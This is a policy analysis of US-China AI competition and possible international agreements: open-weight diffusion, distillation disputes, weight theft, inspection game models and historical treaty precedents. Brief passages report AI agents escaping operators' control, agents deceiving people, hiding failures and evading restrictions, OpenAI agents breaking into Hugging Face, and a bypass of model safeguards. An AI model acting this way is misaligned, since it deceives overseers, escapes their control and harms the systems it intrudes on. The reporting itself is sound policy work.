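Chinese open-weight models have spread widely, though nobody has a good count of their users by country. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that by March 2026 the Hugging Face platform held more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, more than from any other family. The figure does not show where the developers of those models live or how many of the models anyone uses.

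Price is a large part of the appeal. In January, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost a quarter as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and scored the same on Artificial Analysis's index. American companies have come to rely on such models. In July, dozens of start-ups asked the Trump administration to think carefully before banning or strictly curbing foreign ones, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

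Developers can also use published models to train smaller ones. DeepSeek distilled the reasoning of its R1 model into versions with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, the smallest of which fits on an ordinary laptop. The small versions are weaker, but inspectors looking for large groups of chips would not find them.

The best evidence of misuse comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which reported in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026). Some organisations lost services and others suffered break-ins. The weaknesses were old, often the result of years of neglect, and the main change was how quickly attackers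 could find and use them (UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*).

These findings are evidence against the assumption that serious incidents can come only from states able to build frontier models. But the published accounts do not break the attacks down by model, and none of the damage they describe amounts to a national emergency. The resold access would still have given attackers capable models if every developer had kept its weights private.

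The AI agents known so far to have escaped their operators' control did so at American companies. Reuters found at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions, but no evidence that any had escaped, The Straits Times reports. A runaway agent is therefore still most likely to come from a frontier laboratory, even though deliberate misuse can begin almost anywhere. This could change as more people run capable agents on downloaded models without a developer monitoring them.

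### The dispute over distillation

Distillation still requires a good base model, chips and engineers, so it helps a country like China far more than one with no AI developers. Other countries benefit later, when a Chinese company publishes the distilled model's weights. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society describes this sequence in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, and says Washington is discovering that a model's outputs may be a form of technology transfer.

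On 8 September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published their most detailed accusations so far in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had used millions of requests to extract billions of tokens (fragments of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly evaded regional restrictions through a grey market of intermediaries. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

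The dates the agencies give cannot all be right. They say that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, before GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in late September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, such as V3.2, from December 2025.

The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in the second week of June, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 about five weeks later, on 16 July. Fable 5 was offline for part of that time. If the accusation is true, copying can be quick, but data obtained so late probably affected only the final stages of training. The other recent case is Z.ai, which the agencies accuse of distilling GPT-5.5, a model released less than eight weeks before Z.ai's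 GLM-5.2.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and a pretext for "industrial monopoly", and accused the United States of double standards, according to The Straits Times. In July, the Chinese government had itself accused American developers of training on the outputs of Chinese models. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) and The Straits Times report that Moonshot declined to comment and the other five companies did not immediately respond to reporters.

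The two governments disagree more about whether distillation is wrong than about whether it happens. Developers everywhere distil their own models to make cheaper ones, but the United States objects to distilling someone else's model without permission and through disguised accounts.

It is also unclear how much copying has helped Chinese developers. IFP's comparison of compute and capability attributes about six months of China's progress to it, but that figure is only what remains after accounting for chips. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center said that Kimi K3's success owed much to talent, infrastructure and resources. She compared distillation to teaching students to pass tests, which can produce high scores without the same understanding.

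Attempts to stop distillation may provide better evidence. Anthropic reported on 12 October that distillers were extracting 90 to 99 per cent fewer tokens of Claude's reasoning than before (The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*). Claude's written reasoning is more valuable to a distiller than its final answers because it shows how the model solves a problem. Anthropic restricted how this reasoning could be moved between accounts, trained a filter to recognise extraction attempts, banned tens of thousands of accounts and began charging for some blocked requests.

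If a distiller once needed a month to collect enough reasoning, a 90 per cent cut in extraction would stretch that to ten months and a 99 per cent cut to more than eight years. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, and Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the company admits it does not know how long the defences will work against new techniques. Distillers can also turn to other companies' models. If several American developers adopt similar defences and the Chinese lag then grows in 2027, that would strongly suggest that copying had mattered, although tighter chip controls could also widen the lag.

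### Stolen weights

Stealing a model's weights would remove most of the delay. Copying weight files the size of Kimi K3's over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about six hours. The thief would need chips to run the model but would not have to train it. A thief could also take an unreleased model, which a distiller cannot query and other governments may not know exists.

There is much less public evidence of theft than of the other two routes. The American agencies' accusations in September were about companies extracting answers from models, not taking their weights. Weights can spread quickly once they leave a developer's control. In early 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted it online. But many outsiders had copies of LLaMA, whereas companies keep today's closed models on servers that they or their cloud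 providers control.

A government that stole a frontier model would probably keep it secret, but a criminal group might publish it or sell copies. Every other state would then face the dangers of an open-weight model with no lag.

### Closing models and cutting off access

Chinese developers could close the widest of these routes by withholding the weights of their best models. Alibaba has sometimes done this. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max (September 2025) and Qwen 3.6 Plus (March 2026) as available only through Alibaba's own service. Neither gave closed Chinese models much of a lead over open ones. Qwen3-Max scored about a point lower on Epoch AI's index than an open Qwen model released two months earlier, and Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 overtook Qwen 3.6 Plus within three weeks. In July, Alibaba said it would publish the weights of its new flagship, Qwen3.8 Max, according to NDTV.

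Luong says Chinese developers publish their models because free models attract users, whose improvements help the developers compete despite their shortage of chips, and because the Chinese government wants AI adopted quickly across the economy and so supports openness. Commercial pressure could lead developers to keep their models closed. Meta was the main American company to publish the weights of its leading models, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as closed. Moonshot is preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, and investors may object to the company giving away its most valuable product.

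Developers can also delay releasing a model's weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. That delay is short compared with a lag of several months, but long enough to warn other governments.

The Commerce Department imposed a much blunter restriction on 12 June, ordering Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. It was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic responded by turning both models off for everyone until the government relented.

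Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help in finding software flaws. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and that this did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users (LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*).

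On 16 June, four days after the order, Z.ai published GLM-5.2. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), two security firms found it level with leading American models on some tests of finding software flaws and investigating attacks. CAISI, however, placed it about four months behind in hacking. Foreign users who had lost Fable 5 could therefore download a somewhat less advanced model and keep it permanently. Cutting off access to a closed model can withhold only the abilities that open models do not yet have.

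President Trump threatened in July to block American access to Chinese models. A ban would make it harder for American businesses to use them openly, but attackers elsewhere would still have the weights.

### Warnings, tests and limits once weights are public

The main difficulty for a notification agreement is that nobody may be monitoring how an open model is used. OpenAI could tell that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face because it was running them. Z.ai cannot monitor a copy of GLM-5.3 on a rented server in Brazil, so neither it nor the Chinese government could warn anyone about an attack from there. The warning would have to come from the victim, the hosting company or the authorities in the host state. This strengthens the case for wide membership, since states outside the United States and China would give warnings as well as receive them.

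The two leading governments could still warn other states, as nobody else can, when a developer is about to publish a model with dangerous new capabilities or when someone has stolen a closed one. A warning about theft would be especially urgent because the company that lost the model might be the only one able to describe what it can do.

A testing agreement needs far fewer states, because few companies can publish an open-weight model near the frontier. Most are Chinese: Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. American companies also publish weights, but usually for weaker models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 141 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025, two days before the company released the closed GPT-5, which scored 150. An agreement without China would therefore miss most open-weight releases near the frontier. Testers would have to finish before publication, because nobody can recall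 published weights. They would also need to examine each model with its safeguards removed, because a hostile user would remove them.

A limits agreement could stop developers from making stronger models but could not remove the ones already in circulation. The MIRI researchers' draft treaty would require monitoring for any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, but a server running GLM-5.3 needs only eight, which is below that threshold. Members could ban developers from publishing the weights of models above some level of capability, which would mainly require the consent of the few states whose developers can build such models. Members would also have to protect the models they had already built from theft. Otherwise a country outside the agreement could get a stolen frontier model, and inspectors would have no training run to detect.

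## How the size of the gap changes the incentive to sign and comply

A leader and a follower can give up very different things by signing the same agreement, but under a notification agreement the difference is small. The leader has the most capable unreleased models, so it would probably have more of the accidents that worry governments, and each warning could reveal something to the follower about a model it has not seen. The follower would also learn what its own models might do when they reach the same level in a few months. In return, the leader would hear about dangerous Chinese open-weight releases.

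The exchange of accident warnings becomes more even as the gap narrows, because both sides have similar accidents and a warning reveals less that is new. A government that broke its promise by keeping quiet about an accident would gain little, and the other side might mistake the accident for an attack. Notification should therefore suit both governments at almost any size of gap.

A testing delay takes up a larger share of a small lead than of a large one. If only American developers had to wait 30 days for testing before each release, a six-month lead in released models would shrink to five months, and a two-month lead to one. So the closer the follower gets, the more reason the leader has to insist that the follower accept the same delay.

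### What each side wants from a limit

In an agreement on limits, the leader prefers a freeze at current levels, while the follower prefers a common ceiling.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence. Racing improves a state's chance of getting there first, but a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the system, which would harm both. If its rival pauses, a state prefers to pause too when

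C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (its chance of losing) − 1.

Here C is the cost of losing control, as a multiple of the value of winning safely. W is the advantage of winning over losing, from 0 to 1, and σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The chance of losing is the one a state would have if both made the same choice. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formula gives these thresholds:

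| Leader's chance of winning | Leader pauses if C is at least | Follower pauses if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent (no gap) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 73 per cent | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 88 per cent | 0 | 3.6 |

If its rival pauses, a leader far ahead gains little by continuing to race, but a follower far behind gains a lot. A joint pause needs both, so it depends on whether the follower is willing to stop. The follower has less to gain from racing as the gap narrows, so in this respect a smaller gap makes a joint pause easier.

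A small gap also makes the pause more fragile. If the follower kept racing, a leader with an 88 per cent chance of winning would still pause once C reached 1.4. With no gap, neither side would pause alone until C reached 8.9, so near equals will stop only if each trusts the other to stop.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model rival companies that respond to each other over time. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. When the rivals restrain themselves, the follower races until it catches up, the leader may wait for it, and then both advance only as fast as safety work does. The leader has to give up its lead before it gains anything. In one example, a leader that slowed down for a rival that never slowed would earn 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. The slowdown makes sense only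 if the follower will stop racing once the two are level.

Secrecy makes such restraint harder. If each side sees the other's progress only after a delay, one that cheats can build a lead before the other responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of risk, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough. The six weeks that Mythos Preview spent in internal use were a delay of this kind. A notification channel that covered unreleased models could shorten such delays and make a later agreement on limits easier to keep.

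There is also a little experimental evidence about followers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to a player's position in the race, as well as to what the opponent does. This is weak evidence about governments, because the race was short and simplified and the finding came from analysis the researchers had not planned in advance.

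A leader may also prefer to sign later. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the United States should build up a healthy lead and then "cash in" part of it for safety work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) objects that China might go to war before the United States reached superintelligence, and that an American government might not spend the lead on safety. A follower that is catching up also has a reason to wait, because it could later negotiate as an equal. Both sides can therefore put off an agreement that would benefit them today.

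### How often inspectors must catch a cheat

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how good inspections would have to be if two states agreed to pause AI development while one was six months behind. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Catching up takes longer than six months because, in Gan's model, about four-fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's ideas, and the follower has less left to learn from the leader as the gap closes.

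The leader therefore has 12 months to discover the cheating and respond. Whether the follower cheats depends on how much it values each outcome. Gan sets the value of survival at 1 and the value of controlling the technology at 4. The two states share control equally unless one cheats successfully and takes all of it. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 90 per cent if neither state develops AI further, 80 per cent if one does and 60 per cent if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2.

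| Outcome for one state | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It cheats and the other side does not respond in time | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other cheats | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

If inspectors catch a cheating state in time, the other state resumes development and both race. The threat to resume is credible because racing is worth 1.0 to the victim, while waiting is worth only 0.6.

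Suppose inspectors would discover a secret project at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance that they miss it for a whole window of w months is e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

Rearranging gives e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5 ÷ 2.2, so mw must be at least ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), which is 0.383. With a window of 12 months, the minimum rate is 0.383 ÷ 12, or about 0.032 findings a month.

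At that low rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret project and have only a 32 per cent chance of finding it within the window. This is enough to deter cheating because a state that cheats successfully gains only 0.7 over complying, while one that inspectors catch loses 1.5.

The payoffs also limit how much inspection a state will accept. Each state gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race. Gan subtracts 27 × m from each state's payoff for inspections, where m is the number of findings a month, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. The minimum rate needed to deter cheating equals this maximum when the window is 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or about 6.9 months. If the window is any shorter, inspections good enough to deter cheating would take more from each state's payoff than the agreement adds.

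Deterring a rational government is much easier than stopping one that cheats anyway. At the minimum rate, a state that cheated would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent would take 0.19 findings a month (ln(10) ÷ 12), more than three times the rate either state would pay for. These inspections would not satisfy a government that considers even one successful breakout intolerable.

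### Why the window shrinks during a pause

Gan assumes that states keep adding chips during a pause, doubling their compute every six months. A secret project that starts later therefore begins with more chips and takes less time to reach the frozen frontier, even though the visible gap has not changed.

| Months into the pause | Window in months | Findings a month needed | Below the ceiling of 0.056? |
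|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

After 18.9 months, the window has fallen to 6.9 months and the two states would no longer agree to pay for adequate inspections. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement would last 31.8 months, but if they cost twice as much, it could not start. If a state needed two months to resume development after discovering cheating, the agreement would last only 10.9 months. It would last 25.5 months if both states also carried out equal, verified safety research, because that would make the pause safer and so more valuable to keep.

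Another remedy is to put new chips in monitored data centres, as the MIRI researchers' draft treaty would do. If this kept the chips out of secret projects, the window would shrink more slowly.

### What happens when the follower has more chips

A six-month lag gives the leader much less protection if the follower has plenty of compute. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it from violating the agreement would take 0.087 findings a month, well above the ceiling, so the agreement could not start unless inspections became cheaper.

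Gan also calculates how far behind the follower must be for an agreement to be possible at the start, assuming it learns nothing from the leader. The minimum lag is 11.6 months if the two have equal compute, 7.3 months if the follower has half as much and 4.9 months if it has a quarter. IFP estimates that Chinese developers have a sixteenth of the leader's compute, for which the same formula gives about 2.3 months. China's measured lag of four to seven months would be long enough, though copying would give the leader less time than this calculation suggests.

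China could reasonably ask the United States to lift its chip controls in return for signing an agreement on AI limits. But more chips would help China catch up faster if it cheated, so lifting the controls to get China to sign could make the agreement harder to enforce.

If the two sides are level, a side that cheats moves ahead at once. Whether an agreement can start, and how long it can last, then depends on how big a lead that side needs to win. An agreement cannot start if a six-month lead is enough, but it can last 12.4 months if winning takes a 12-month lead.

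A large American lead could also discourage China from signing. If the leader would win 60 per cent of control in an open race, the follower gains less from a pause and more from cheating, and the agreement lasts only 2.9 months. A lead gives the leader time to respond but can leave the follower with too little to gain from complying. Gan does not connect these two effects, so the model cannot be used to find the best size of gap for an agreement.

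### The inputs behind the 18.9 months

Gan chose the values assigned to survival and control, the catastrophe risks, the cost of inspections and the growth of compute. Gan also assumed that the follower would have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, the agreement may last only 12.4 months. None of these figures is an estimate of what the American or Chinese government believes.

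The results are very sensitive to some of these assumptions. The model of AI development that Gan uses implies much larger risks than the payoffs do, with an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race and 2.3 per cent after a 36-month pause. With those risks, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that the victim of cheating would rather wait than resume development, so its threat to resume would not be credible. In a milder version, with a 28 per cent risk from racing, the agreement lasts about three days. The general result that growing compute shortens the period in which the agreement works is more reliable than any of the dates.

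Real governments also do not know each other's payoffs. If one of them secretly valued control at 6 instead of 4, deterring it would take 0.048 findings a month, and inspections designed for a value of 4 would not deter it. The model also assumes every finding is true, but in practice a false alarm could restart the race when nobody had cheated.

Gan also leaves out the secrets the leader might lose to foreign inspectors. If that loss doubled the leader's total cost, the leader would refuse to sign even if the follower's cost stayed the same.

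### The effect of a third country and of delay

Gan's model has no third country, but a small change to the figures shows how one could affect the agreement. Suppose an outsider might reach the frontier during the pause and set off a race. Each signatory's gain from cooperating falls in proportion to the chance of this happening, while the value of successful cheating stays at 3.2. If the chance is 10 per cent, the shortest workable window rises from 6.9 months to 9.8, and the agreement lasts about 8 months instead of 19. Above about 16 per cent, the agreement could not start.

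Roussel and colleagues, who also model only two states, likewise expect that more players would make a pause harder to achieve. Barnett (2026), a researcher at MIRI, points out in *The Closing Window* that the United States and China now dominate both AI and world politics, so each could bring its allies into an agreement. Negotiators will have more governments to satisfy if more countries learn to build advanced AI, and the two leaders will find it harder to bring others along if fewer countries side clearly with either of them.

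Delay makes this more likely. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The requirement for a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would fall to 10²⁴ FLOP in just over four years at the slower rate, or in little more than a year at the faster one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that more actors could then violate an agreement, and that enforcing it would become harder.

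Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and considers five of them almost impossible to reverse. One of the five is training a catastrophically dangerous model, because no state can prove to another that it has deleted every copy.

Waiting could help in other ways. Inspection technology may become cheaper, which in Gan's example adds more than a year to the agreement. Governments may also become more afraid of losing control of AI. Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes to argue that this fear has been growing since 2023. However, it has not yet made the American or Chinese government willing to accept limits.

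The case for acting early is therefore strongest when measures require little of countries and preserve the option of a later agreement. Barnett recommends tracking chips, developing ways to monitor them, and exchanging information with China about data centres and unreleased models. Rendall and colleagues think that joint safety research might succeed even if limits fail, because it would make whichever country reached superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it. That gives both the leading country and the one behind it a reason to take part.

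### A four-month way out

An agreement can also let its members leave if a country outside it starts to catch up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines China and the members of NATO signing an agreement to cap training compute. A country that was far behind and hasn't signed then obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. Members need to be free to resume development before that country overtakes them.

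Finke recommends letting members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. If members gave notice on the day an outsider began building at that speed, the restrictions would end at about the time the data centre was finished. If the outsider took 12 months, the fastest planned time for a gigawatt site, members would have eight months to notice the site and decide whether to withdraw.

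The rule is less safe if members discover the site late. If they noticed a four-month project only after two months, the outsider could begin training two months before members were free to respond. Finke assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth in compute. With good monitoring of chip sales, members would get more warning and could agree to a longer notice period.

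By contrast, the MIRI researchers' draft treaty sets a 12-month wind-down for departing members and allows force against outsiders as a last resort. These terms make it harder for a member to use a foreign project as an excuse to leave, but the members must be willing and able to stop that project.

An exit clause is risky because the United States or China could use it to abandon the agreement for reasons it wasn't meant to cover. Finke would leave it out if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. If only one outside country could build it, persuading that country to sign would therefore let the others commit more firmly.

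## How earlier treaties decided whose signature counted

Negotiators of earlier treaties also had to decide which states they could do without. They wrote these decisions into the rules on who could join and when the treaty took effect.

| Treaty | Signatures needed | Time from signing to taking effect | Closest AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | The United States and the Soviet Union | None | Notification |
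| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Five named powers | 18 months | Limits |
| Nuclear test ban treaty, 1996 | 44 listed states | Still not in force | Limits |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Eleven members with two-thirds of consumption | 15 months | Limits |
| Early notification convention, 1986 | Any three states | One month | Notification |

### Two navies

In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships bumped into each other, and aircraft from both sides made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Two signatures were enough for the Incidents at Sea treaty because these two navies were causing the problem and their own officers could stop it. Naval staffs settled the text in two nine-day sessions. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this speed to the practical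 subject and the lack of political attention.

They also postponed the hardest question. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, and the Americans refused. The agreement banned simulated attacks and other harassment, and left distances to a committee. The two sides still had not agreed on distances 45 years later, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The American and Chinese governments could likewise open an AI channel for the incidents they both recognise and argue about borderline cases later.

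The agreement, as quoted in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016), required the US and Soviet navies to share information about collisions and other incidents through naval attachés and to meet every year. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans complained of eight incidents in the Barents Sea and considered postponing that year's meeting. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that a legal adviser argued the meeting was the proper place to complain, and that the delegation went to Moscow in May. In 1983 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said that Soviet harassment had stopped after such complaints, and that the Americans had changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

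The agreement has worked less well against deliberate provocation. In February 2017 a Russian attack jet flew at more than 500 knots within 200 yards of an American destroyer in the Black Sea.

Eleven other NATO states later made their own agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. The wording hardly changed, so a text written for two countries can spread without a large conference. But it can spread slowly. Britain was the first to copy the US–Soviet text, and did so only in 1986. After the same delay, the first copy of a US–China AI channel would be agreed in 2040.

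In 2014, 21 countries, including the United States and China, jointly adopted a non-binding code for encounters at sea. China had opposed earlier drafts that suggested the code might be legally binding. Taiwan could not sign the code but reportedly follows it, and could perhaps be involved in an AI agreement in the same way.

### Five naval powers

The Washington Naval Treaty (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) took effect only when all five signatories had ratified it. The signatories had the largest navies, so limits on their battleships would cover most of the arms race. The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons of capital ships (the largest warships), Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each.

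Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage but accepted 60. Its chief delegate saw that the treaty would also force the Americans to shrink their fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. So a country that is behind may accept a lower limit if it expects to do worse in an open race. China has less reason to expect to do worse in an open AI race, because it has stayed only a few months behind despite having far less compute.

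The treaty also barred the five powers from building warships above its limits for non-members, and from selling or giving their own warships to any foreign navy. An AI treaty could similarly ban exporting chips and publishing model weights.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 defined a capital ship as one of more than 10,000 tons or with guns larger than eight inches, so its members began a new race to build cruisers within those limits. They had to negotiate again in 1927 and 1930. A cap on training compute would similarly encourage developers to train just below it and improve their models in other ways.

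The treaty scheduled a conference on technical change eight years after it took effect. AI treaties would need much more frequent reviews. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found proposed compute thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and calls to revise them every year or even every couple of months.

Any member could end the treaty for everyone by giving two years' notice. Japan did so in December 1934, and the limits expired on 31 December 1936, as Time reported. Two years was a reasonable warning when a battleship took years to build, but in an AI treaty it would leave members bound long after an outsider had overtaken them. Finke recommends four months, which is shorter than about 70 per cent of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements.

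### Forty-four vetoes

The nuclear test ban treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it. The drafters listed the states that took part in the 1996 disarmament conference and had nuclear power or research reactors. A reactor was a rough sign that a state might be able to build a bomb, and this criterion covered India, Israel and Pakistan as well as the five recognised nuclear powers. Some of the five did not want to give up testing while India, Israel and Pakistan remained free to continue.

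The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 listed states ratify it, which gives each of them a veto. India objected to being listed and refused to sign. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, China signed but did not ratify, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. At the end of 2025, nine of the 44 required ratifications were missing.

The treaty has still had some effect. Its signatories support a worldwide network of stations that detect explosions, and from 1999 to 2025 North Korea was the only state known to have exploded a nuclear device. But no state can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. The same delay would seriously weaken an agreement to limit AI, which would need inspections from the start.

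### Two-thirds of consumption

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. To take effect, it needed at least eleven ratifications, from members that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption of these chemicals in 1986. The first members could therefore be sure that most of the market would face the same limits, and no small state could block the treaty.

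Members also had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, although a non-member that showed it was meeting the limits could be exempt. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to help them. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol, and the world has stopped using nearly all the chemicals it originally covered.

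The protocol is encouraging for a limits agreement because it began with the main users, then penalized other countries for staying out and offered them money to join. But manufacturers could develop substitutes for most of the chemicals, whereas a government that gives up a more capable AI model has no obvious substitute.

### Any three states

In April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government announced the accident. Five months later, governments at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. Any state could join, and three were enough to bring the convention into force. Countries without reactors needed warnings too, because radiation can reach them. There was no reason to delay the first warnings until everyone had joined.

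After an accident, a member must immediately notify the agency and any state that may be physically affected. The agency passes the warning on, even to affected states that have not joined. Members must keep a contact point available at all times. They can mark information as confidential, and reporting accidents that involve nuclear weapons is optional.

The convention now has 132 member states, but only 31 of them have a working nuclear power plant, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. When China signed, it said it would apply the convention even before it took effect for China, because nuclear safety was urgent. China refused to be bound by arbitration or the International Court of Justice, according to the IAEA. It might be more willing to join an AI notification agreement that didn't require members to accept binding rulings on disputes.

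Wide membership has not guaranteed warnings. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive material. French investigators used measurements from 28 countries to place the most likely source between the Volga and the Urals, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Russia, a member of the convention, denied that any accident on its territory was responsible. ENSREG, the group of European nuclear regulators, regretted that an international commission investigating the release reached no joint conclusion. Even if the release did come from Russia, the government may not have had to report it, because the convention covers only releases that could matter for safety in another state, and levels in the rest of Europe were very low. An AI agreement would have the same problem with incidents near its reporting threshold.

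### A compute threshold for AI

If an AI treaty copied the Montreal rule, it would take effect only once states with two-thirds of the world's AI compute had joined. If the chips added since 2022 are a fair guide to the total, the United States has about 72 per cent and would meet that threshold alone, so the treaty could take effect without China.

Raising the threshold does not solve the problem, because no threshold can require both the United States and China to sign and also let them bring the agreement into force alone. China has about 10 per cent, so its signature is necessary only if the threshold is above 90 per cent, but the two countries together have just 82 per cent. If chips are counted by owner, the threshold would have to be above about 95 per cent, because Chinese companies own only about 5 per cent.

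Shares of compute also change quickly. Because the American share of new compute is growing, a two-thirds rule based on each year's additions would have required a second state in 2024 but not in 2025. The Montreal negotiators avoided such changes by using figures for a single past year. For AI, one past year's figures would soon cover only a small fraction of the chips in use.

### A named list for AI

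A named list could make both leaders' signatures necessary, but its other members would depend on how negotiators chose them. These are the states that would qualify in December 2026 under four possible tests:

| Test | States on the list |
|---|---|
| Best model no more than 12 months behind the frontier | United States, China |
| Developed a notable model in 2025 | United States, China, South Korea, Canada, France, Britain |
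| Makes advanced AI chips, or memory or machinery for them | United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea, Netherlands, Japan |
| Has a machine that could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months | At least the United States, China and Germany |

Small details affect which countries make each list. France misses the first list by about a month, because Mistral is about 13 months behind. Britain would be on that list if negotiators counted Google DeepMind's work in London. The second list leaves out Taiwan and the Netherlands, even though chip production depends on both.

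A treaty that required every state on any of these lists to ratify would need at least ten ratifications, including Taiwan's, which China would not accept. If each state independently had a 90 per cent chance of ratifying (an illustrative figure), the chance of all ratifying would be 81 per cent for two states, 35 per cent for ten and 1 per cent for 44.

The last list would go out of date fastest. The roughly 24,000 H100s needed to qualify would have cost around $750 million in 2025. The Washington treaty took 18 months to come into force. In that time, at the rates of efficiency gain Barnett cites, the number of chips needed for an equally capable model would fall to between about 4,600 and about 50. Dozens of states could then qualify. The chip-supply list would last longer because new producers take many years to catch up.

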